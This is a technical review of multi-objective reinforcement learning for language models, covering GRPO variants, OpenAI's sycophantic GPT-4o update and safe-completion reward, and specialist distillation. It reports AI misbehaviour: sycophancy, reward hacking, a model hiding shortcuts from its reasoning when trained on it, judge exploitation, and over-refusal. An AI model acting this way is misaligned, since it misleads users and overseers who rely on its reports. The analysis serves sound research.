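All rollouts in a group share this denominator, so CorrGRPO changes only how much each prompt counts and can't separate responses that have the same total reward. It also doesn't fix NVIDIA's example. If one rollout fails both tests and the other passes one, only one reward varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. If the other passes both, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the denominator is 2 and the advantages are again ±0.5.

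CorrGRPO nevertheless beat GDPO at writing code. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, including ones for passing all tests and for speed. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
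| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperforms GRPO only at the largest size. Reward collapse may matter less for final performance than NVIDIA's analysis suggests, since CorrGRPO does not prevent it and still performs best.

CorrGRPO was also tested on safety, though only against GRPO. In this test, an agent has to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, CorrGRPO cut the rate of successful attacks from 8.8% to 5.5%, from 13.5% to 6.2% and from 13.9% to 8.0% for three Qwen models. On another benchmark not used in training, GRPO reduced the 7B model's success at ordinary tasks from 65% to 30%, while CorrGRPO reduced it only to 60%. The results on the training benchmark, AgentDojo, are less clear. Two of the three models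 completed more tasks under attack than with GRPO, but slightly more attacks on them also succeeded.

### Dropping conflicting rollouts and getting them back

GDPO still adds the advantages together, so a rollout that does well on one reward and badly on another gets a weak signal. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops such rollouts. The strict version sets a rollout's advantage to zero if any two of its reward-wise advantages have opposite signs. A softer version does so only if the advantages cancel too much when added. GD²PO also gives less weight to prompts that lose many rollouts. In the example with four answers, P, R and S each do well on one reward and badly on the other, so only Q remains and the prompt gets a quarter of its full weight.

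This is the on-policy counterpart of RCS, and it has a similar drawback. The strict version drops a rollout with advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, even though their sum is clearly positive. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GPDPO* that 23% to 27% of the rollouts dropped in a tool-calling task matched the correct call exactly. Whether a rollout is dropped also depends on the rest of its group. When they enlarged groups from 4 rollouts to 64, the decision changed for 16% of the original rollouts with two rewards and 27% with three.

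GPDPO recovers some of this information by comparing rollouts directly. Q dominates P, R and S because it is at least as good as each of them on both rewards and better on one. GPDPO turns these comparisons into three preference pairs and adds a loss on them much like DPO's, using rollouts the model has already produced. The loss compares the current policy with the version that generated the rollouts, and updates only the probabilities of rollouts that the filter dropped.

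Xu and colleagues tested GDPO on API-Bank, a set of 597 tool-calling questions. They rewarded correctness and longer reasoning, with an optional third reward for format.

| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.8% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.8% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
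| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.2% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |

GPDPO has the highest accuracy in every row, but each figure comes from a single training run, and most of the gaps are only one or two points. An ablation supports the mechanism better. When Xu and colleagues chose pairs by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy on the first row fell to 61.8%, below GD²PO, so the extra pairs help only if the rewards agree on them.

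*SAW*, *GD2PO* and *GPDPO* together contain twelve outside comparisons of GDPO and GRPO on tool calling. GDPO was more accurate in eight and less accurate in four, a much weaker record than in NVIDIA's own tests.

### Tests of helpfulness and safety

Most of this evidence concerns objectives that a program can check. NVIDIA tested correctness, format, length and bugs; Lu and colleagues tested accuracy, length and clarity; and GPDPO rewarded correctness, format and length. SAW was tested on tool calling and summaries. Apart from CorrGRPO's agents, only GD²PO and ORPG have been tested on safety, which both weighed against helpfulness.

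*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient (ORPG). Like GAPO, it computes a separate gradient for each objective, but it also adjusts gradients that agree. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8). ORPG replaces their lengths, 4 and 1, with the square roots, 2 and 1, adds the two vectors and scales the result to the length of the ordinary sum. It then mixes this vector with the ordinary sum, using more of it the more closely the gradients agree. With the mixing at full strength, the change in helpfulness is 18.1, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary sum, and the change in safety is 3.6, compared with 3.4.

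If the gradients conflict, ORPG removes from each the component that opposes the other. In the example used earlier to illustrate GAPO, the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding them raises helpfulness by 13.6 but lowers safety by 1.4, while ORPG's update raises helpfulness by 10.2 and safety by 0.6. When one objective has priority, ORPG leaves that objective's gradient unchanged and corrects only the other.

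Both papers trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and scored their responses to Alpaca and two safety datasets. The table gives average helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Higher is better for both.

| Test | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict | ORPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 / 6.34 | 5.22 / 6.30 | 5.27 / 6.35 | |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.87 / 5.98 | 5.06 / 6.14 | 5.16 / 6.24 | |
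| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5.11 / 6.41 | 5.17 / 6.44 | 5.17 / 6.46 | 5.59 / 6.90 |

GDPO improves both objectives over GRPO on the two Qwen models, although the gain on Qwen3-4B is tiny. On Llama, it improves helpfulness but slightly reduces harmlessness. GD²PO outperforms GDPO in the GD²PO paper, but its lead almost disappears in Fang and colleagues' test.

ORPG's lead is much larger, but little of it comes from handling conflicting gradients. It still scored 5.56 and 6.86 without its rule for conflicting gradients, compared with 5.21 and 6.71 without its rule for agreeing ones. The gradients agreed through most of training, and ORPG corrected a conflict in only 6.5% of updates. This is unsurprising, because a helpful answer to an ordinary instruction is usually harmless too. Liu and colleagues found persistent conflicts on the same kind of data, but they counted individual rollouts,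 whose disagreements can average out over a batch.

The size of ORPG's gain is harder to explain, because its rule for gradients that agree changes an update only slightly. Its three training runs ended within a few thousandths of a point of one another, which could mean that they all approached the highest scores the reward models give. Both papers scored their models with the same reward models used in training, so these tests can't rule out reward hacking.

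Fang and colleagues' mathematics test has a different weakness, which is that ORPG compared lengths only among correct answers, while GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO also received the length reward for wrong answers. ORPG raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 66.7% and shortened responses by 19%, while accuracy fell to between 59% and 61% with the other three methods. A fairer comparison would have used GDPO with NVIDIA's conditional reward, which had also turned a loss of accuracy on AIME into a gain.

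## What developers report from their own models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini

Nearly all the models trained in the studies above had at most eight billion parameters. Information about how companies balance objectives in their own, much larger models comes mainly from the companies themselves. They rarely release the training data, reward models or test prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Few of their comparisons change one thing at a time, and they choose which results to publish. Their reports are most credible when they describe a failure, as OpenAI did after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

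### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains model updates. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning on good answers from people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights.

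The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A weighted sum can produce this result. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If user ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by 1 − 5w. It wins at a weight of 0.15 and loses at 0.3, although its primary score is higher in both cases. Now suppose a second new signal also scores the flattering answer four points higher. Adding either signal alone at 0.15 leaves the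 frank answer ahead by 0.25, so a developer who tests the two changes separately would approve both, but adding them together puts the frank answer behind by 0.5.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no run without the rating signal, so the ratings may have mattered less than the other changes.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Besides being given too much weight, short-term feedback is itself flawed, because a user rates praise for his business plan when he reads it, before he has lost any money on the plan.

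### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those on behaviour, gave good results. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's rules for model behaviour already discouraged it.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on users' ratings should do well on them, so this result was weak evidence that the answers were good. The academic papers that score a model with the reward models used to train it have the same weakness.

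Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new versions early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

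### Safe-completion training

OpenAI has published more detail about how it balances helpfulness and safety. Its earlier reasoning models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this was by comparing two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that begins "Tell me how to".

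Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, assesses the safety of the answer rather than the prompt. Each category of risk, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, has a written specification of what makes an answer unsafe. An answer about illicit behaviour is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may therefore answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known ones, but not with instructions. The exception is a prompt in which the user clearly states an intention to do harm, which the model should decline even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

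The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI adds the specification to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model removes examples whose answers it judges unsafe. The model being trained then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt, without the specification, so it has to learn the rules. OpenAI had used the same procedure to train o3 to choose between complying and refusing. With the new examples, the model learns to give three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

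The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, each of which gives a score from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the specification, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals in another way, for instance with safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is their product:

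$$r = h \cdot s$$

### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

The first three answers below come from the earlier example about the locked car, with their scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| General method, then a referral | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
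| Refusal that suggests a spare key or a breakdown service | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Among the first three, no weighted sum ranks the compromise first, but the product does. Alternating between full instructions and refusals also scores zero, because each answer scores zero.

When the safety score is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by the helpfulness score gives a conditional reward that counts helpfulness only if the answer is safe, much as Llama 2's rule did on most prompts.

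Multiplication also makes the reward for safety depend on helpfulness. If only direct help counted, the model would get no reward for refusing to give bomb-making instructions. Giving credit for a good refusal, as in the last row, solves this problem.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but the formula is less strict than that. A fully helpful answer with a mild violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) earns 0.70, while a fully safe but less helpful one (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.60. Squaring the safety score would reverse the order by lowering the first reward to 0.49. Exponents set the relative weight of the scores in a product, and OpenAI's formula gives both an exponent of one. The balance therefore depends on how the two reward models are calibrated, especially on how low they score borderline answers.

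Multiplying scores also requires them to have a meaningful zero. The zero point is arbitrary in the Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't matter in a weighted sum. But multiplying two bad scores, −2 and −3, gives 6, the same as multiplying two good scores, 2 and 3. Developers therefore have to convert ordinary reward-model scores to a fixed scale before multiplying them.

### Comparison with refusal training

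OpenAI trained two models, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety data. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but these two differ in many other ways.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into harmless, ambiguous and harmful, marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The table shows how safe completion changed the results on each objective relative to refusal training.

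| Request | Matched pair: safety | Matched pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety | GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Ambiguous | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Harmful | About the same | Over 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The gain in safety on ambiguous requests is the most useful result, because these are the prompts where judging the user's intention fails. The matched pair also shows that the gain doesn't depend on GPT-5 being a stronger model.

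The large gain in helpfulness on harmful requests means less than it seems. The rating scale gives a flat refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. Safe completion trains the model to replace flat refusals with explanations and alternatives, so the model's helpfulness score was bound to rise. The refusals become more pleasant and sometimes useful, but users still don't get what they asked for.

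In the matched comparison, safe completion did slightly worse on safety in one category, harmful requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures are probably less serious. In general, when models trained with safe completion gave unsafe answers, a grader rated a smaller share of them as moderately or highly harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers received those ratings, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The reward could produce both the extra failures and the lower severity, since it is zero for a severe violation but can still be fairly high for a mild one.

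On the same biological prompts, the matched models were equally safe, and safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point.

The automatic grader scored safety against the same OpenAI policy that the models were trained on, so people who had not seen the policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Measure | Matched pair: refusal | Matched pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
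|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, fell by a third in the matched pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred safe completion when they weighed the two qualities together. These results are the strongest evidence for the method because they show gains on both objectives and don't rely on OpenAI's graders.

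Comparing the matched pair doesn't show which part of the method helped, because the two models differed in both their SFT examples and their rewards. OpenAI also reports no version that adds the scores instead of multiplying them, so a model trained on the new examples with a weighted sum might have done just as well.

### Later models, up to GPT-6

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. It says in the GPT-5 card that every GPT-5 model uses safe completion. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5.

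OpenAI renamed its main safety measure but changed little of what it measures. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" and checked only that the answer was not disallowed. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 still listed these tests under "Disallowed Content". In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a "Safe Completions" section, with the safe completion rate as its main measure. Like "not_unsafe", this rate measures whether the model's response is not disallowed, but it now covers the model's actions too. A flat refusal passes, so the rate measures only the safety half of what safe-completion training rewards.

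OpenAI therefore also measures helpfulness on legitimate requests and plots it against the safe handling of harmful ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer needless or judgmental warnings. The section doesn't describe the training reward, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. OpenAI also changed GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data and gave it new training against attacks, and either could have contributed to the improvement.

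The test prompts favour newer models to some extent. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models score low on them. A new model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would appear to be an improvement. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of known attacks, where it expected older models to score lower because the attacks were designed to defeat them. It also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and that changes in policies and graders make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

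GPT-6 Astra applies different limits to different users. For users who are or may be under 18, it has stricter rules on subjects like eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous challenges, and it followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 in all six categories tested. For users flagged as a possible high risk, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of ambiguous requests. This is a form of steerable trade-off that OpenAI controls, whereas Rewards-in-Context lets the user choose.

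OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on safe completion for challenging prompts, for users under 18 and for agents.

### Gemini 4 Argon: training on written reasoning

Google's experience with Gemini shows that an objective can appear to improve when it has not. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate how training directly on a model's written reasoning affects reward hacking, the use of shortcuts to raise the reward. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts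 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If these figures describe the same set of solutions, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot.

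In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the concealment. It doesn't show that such training caused the increase in shortcuts, which can become more common in reinforcement learning anyway as a model learns what earns the reward.

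The reward models in OpenAI's safe-completion training receive only the prompt and the final answer, so they don't directly reward or penalize the reasoning. That may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

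## Training specialists and combining them by distillation

SIPO trains one specialist per objective and mixes their probabilities with MOD at every token, so all the specialists have to keep running after release. Many models described in 2026 technical reports also start as separate specialists, which lets different teams work on safety and coding in parallel, but these specialists are merged into a single model before release. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to merge specialists. In MOPD, a student model answers prompts and is trained to match the token probabilities of the specialist responsible for each prompt.

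### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Rewarded soups, an older method from 2023, merges specialists without further training. It averages the parameters of copies of a model trained with PPO on different rewards, and the weights in the average set the trade-off between those rewards.

Suppose K specialists with parameters φ_k all started from the same checkpoint θ_s. The equal average of the checkpoint and the specialists is

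$$\theta_0 = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(\theta_s + \sum_k \phi_k\Big) = \theta_s + \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_k (\phi_k - \theta_s)$$

With six specialists, the merged model receives a seventh of each one's change. How much of a specialist's ability this preserves depends on the skill. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, moved a model's parameters gradually from the checkpoint to each of six specialists. Most of the improvement in business understanding came early. General reasoning and business tasks that require tools improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were close to the specialist's. The equal average therefore recovered 74% of the business-understanding specialist's gain but did worse than the original checkpoint on the other two skills.

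Two refinements of the equal average helped somewhat. Task Arithmetic adds half of each specialist's change instead of a seventh. TIES keeps only the largest fifth of the entries in each change and resolves cases where specialists would move a parameter in opposite directions. Across all six skills, the equal average recovered 24% of the specialists' gain, Task Arithmetic 37% and TIES 42%.

### How the student learns from its teachers

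One step of MOPD goes as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The training system passes the response to the specialist for that type of prompt.
3. At every position, the specialist calculates its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence, where p is the student's distribution over next tokens v and q is the specialist's:

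$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

A network first computes a score for each token, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Gradient descent on this loss changes each logit in proportion to

$$-\,p(v)\Big[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Suppose a student model answering the locked-car question has generated "First, you should", and the safety specialist scores the next word. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the step size is one.

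| Next word | Student | Safety specialist | Change in logit | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedge | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.73 | 0.33 |
| check | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.43 | 0.52 |
| call | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.31 | 0.15 |

The loss falls from 1.27 to 0.61. The specialist gives "call" a higher probability than "check", but "check" gets the larger push because reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability. Further steps would eventually bring the student to the specialist's distribution. If the student had given "call" a probability of 0.001, the push would have been less than 0.01, so a student learns slowly when it gives very low probability to the words the specialist rates most likely.

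MOPD gives each token its own signal, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Fine-tuning on the specialist's responses also gives a signal at every token, but only for text the specialist wrote. In MOPD, the student can write a bad first sentence and still learn how the specialist would continue from there.

With one teacher per prompt, each response is trained toward only one objective, but the developer has to decide which specialist teaches which prompts. If the locked-car question goes to a safety specialist, the student learns caution, and if it goes to a helpfulness specialist, the student learns to give instructions. A developer can also choose the teacher at random, picking the first with probability w. The expected loss at a given position is then w·KL(p‖q₁) + (1 − w)·KL(p‖q₂), which is smallest when the student's distribution p is the weighted geometric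 mean of the specialists' distributions q₁ and q₂. Random routing therefore trains a single model to reproduce the mixture that MOD calculates while generating a response.

### Twelve teachers in Solar Open 2

Solar Open 2 is a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. According to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it had twelve teachers in three families. The reasoning teachers specialised in mathematics, science and code, and five others specialised in agent work such as software engineering and search. The alignment family had separate teachers for instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention, which means declining to answer when unsure. Each teacher went through SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain.

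Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, and the reverse KL is the only training objective. Upstage left out a reward for correct answers because the specialists had already trained on such rewards. Omitting the reward removes the need to balance it against the KL term and lets the student write one response per prompt instead of a group. However, the student also loses the chance to surpass its teachers. Upstage adds that the student has no reward to hack, but the student still copies any shortcuts the specialists learned during their own reinforcement learning.

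The report gives detailed results for reasoning and agent work. Among the open models compared, Solar Open 2 scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test (86.2%), and LiveCodeBench, a programming test (92.4%). On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it scored 70.4%, behind two rivals that scored 73% and 73.8%.

There is much less evidence on the alignment side, since neither the English nor the Korean benchmark suite tests safety or abstention. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 26.6%. Solar Open 2's widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributes to Korean norms about what is harmful or contested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash belongs to a family that also used multi-teacher distillation, so the result is weak evidence on whether separate alignment teachers help.

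Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven teachers, six of them trained with reinforcement learning, and lists calibrated abstention among the merged model's abilities. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that distillation reduced the see-saw effect, in which merging several experts improves one ability at the expense of another.

### Beam's alignment teacher

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, had only two teachers, one for reasoning and agent work and one for alignment, so the alignment teacher had to balance several objectives itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first and allows no exceptions to them. Accuracy and instruction following come next, and helpfulness is a default that other instructions can override.

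These objectives interfered with each other during training. In some tasks, the model learned to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added two graders, one to penalize unnecessary content and one to penalize withheld answers, and multiplied the helpfulness reward by their penalties.

For factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so a model with a 40% chance of being right scores higher on average by abstaining. An earlier version used five reward levels to distinguish confident answers from hedged ones, but it failed because the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. With the simpler reward, the model made fewer confident errors, and its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same.

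The starting model rarely abstained, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce until Reflection added examples of abstention to the SFT data. The report gives a formula for this effect. If a share π of responses shows some behaviour, and those responses score g standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

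where κη is a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour present in half the responses spreads about five times as fast as an equally well-rewarded one present in 5%. Reflection fitted the constant on one run and predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that the SFT data affects the balance between objectives as well as the rewards do.

### What changed when Reflection merged the two

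The student was first trained with SFT on both teachers' data and on responses the teachers had written. SFT alone did not bring the student to the teachers' level, so MOPD followed. The agentic teacher supervised responses to code, mathematics and search prompts, and the alignment teacher supervised those on safety, conversation and factual calibration. The two teachers were equally likely to supervise responses on instruction following and long documents.

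| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

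Although the method only trains the merged model to imitate its teachers, the model beat the agentic teacher on six of ten coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, and beat the alignment teacher on all five of that teacher's benchmarks.

The merged model did not reproduce the alignment teacher's safety behaviour as closely. Reflection reports relative changes at each stage and the released model's final rates. If each change is relative to the stage before, the earlier rates were approximately these:

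| Stage | Refuses or redirects harmful requests | Complies with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher, after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Merged model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher safer but too cautious, perhaps because its safety data had five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Distillation then undid more than half of the gain on harmful requests and most of the loss on harmless ones. Reflection saw the same reversal in earlier versions. All safety prompts went to the alignment teacher, so a student that copied it perfectly would have kept its rates. The reversal probably happened because the many prompts taught by the agentic teacher also made the student more willing to comply. The student's final balance is arguably better than the one safety training produced in the teacher.

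Model size had a larger effect on over-refusal. In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusals by 49%, while its success in handling harmful requests fell by 3%.

Reflection also checked whether the merged model switched between two personalities depending on the type of prompt. When it put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts, the model still reasoned well. However, models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour. A useful further test would be to put harmful requests inside prompts that look like ordinary coding tasks.

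### Branch and Consolidate

Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared ways of merging the same specialists using a 35-billion-parameter model, which company reports rarely do. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint with large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning. The specialists covered instruction following, visual perception, business tasks that require tools, business understanding, general reasoning and domain reasoning. These are abilities, which don't conflict by definition the way helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

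The main measure is the share of the specialists' average gain that a merged model recovers. The checkpoint averaged 70.10, and the specialists averaged 73.67, with each scored in its own domain. A merged model that averages 71.17 has therefore recovered 1.07 of the 3.57 points gained, or 30%.

| Method | Business tasks with tools | General reasoning | Average of six | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
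| Original checkpoint | 72.9 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 0% |
| SFT on correct specialist responses | 70.7 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 10.7% |
| Distillation on specialist responses | 73.2 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 24.2% |
| Plain MOPD | 69.3 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 30.0% |
| TIES merging | 72.2 | 75.2 | 71.6 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD | 73.5 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 79.8% |
| Their recipe, first stage | 74.4 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 91.3% |
| Their recipe, both stages | 74.3 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 97.0% |
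| Specialists | 74.6 | 79.2 | 73.7 | 100% |

IM-MOPD, the best earlier method, starts distillation from a merged model. The differences in recovery rate look large partly because the specialists' gain was small. The full recipe's recovery rate is 86 percentage points higher than SFT's, which amounts to 3.1 points on the benchmarks.

The comparison may also be unfair to SFT, because every trained baseline used the new recipe's batch size and learning rate. That learning rate, 1e-6, suits distillation but is low for SFT.

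### Why plain distillation recovered so little

The first stage of the recipe changes plain MOPD in four ways. It starts from the average of the checkpoint and the specialists. It trains mainly on prompts that the specialist solved and the checkpoint failed, and returns to prompts the student gets wrong. It gives every specialist equal weight in the loss. Finally, a frozen copy of the merged starting model serves as an extra teacher on prompts the checkpoint could already solve, which keeps the student from drifting. Liang and colleagues then changed one element at a time:

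| Change to the first stage | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the original checkpoint | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
| Don't return to failed prompts | 85.3% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |
| Remove the frozen copy | 60.8% |
| Compare only the sampled token | 72.6% |
| Use forward KL | 44.6% |

Plain MOPD has the first five of these faults. The reductions they cause separately add up to 101 percentage points, but plain MOPD recovers only 61 points less than the first stage, so their effects overlap.

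Averaging over all tokens gives more weight to specialists whose domains need long answers. *Open-MOPD* (2026) had found the same problem in a smaller model. The checkpoint's responses averaged 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in perception. With equal numbers of prompts, these two domains would supply 30% and 6% of the tokens. The recipe instead averages within each response, then over each teacher's prompts, and finally over the teachers:

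$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i=1}^{N_m}\;\frac{1}{T_{mi}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{mi}} d_{mit}$$

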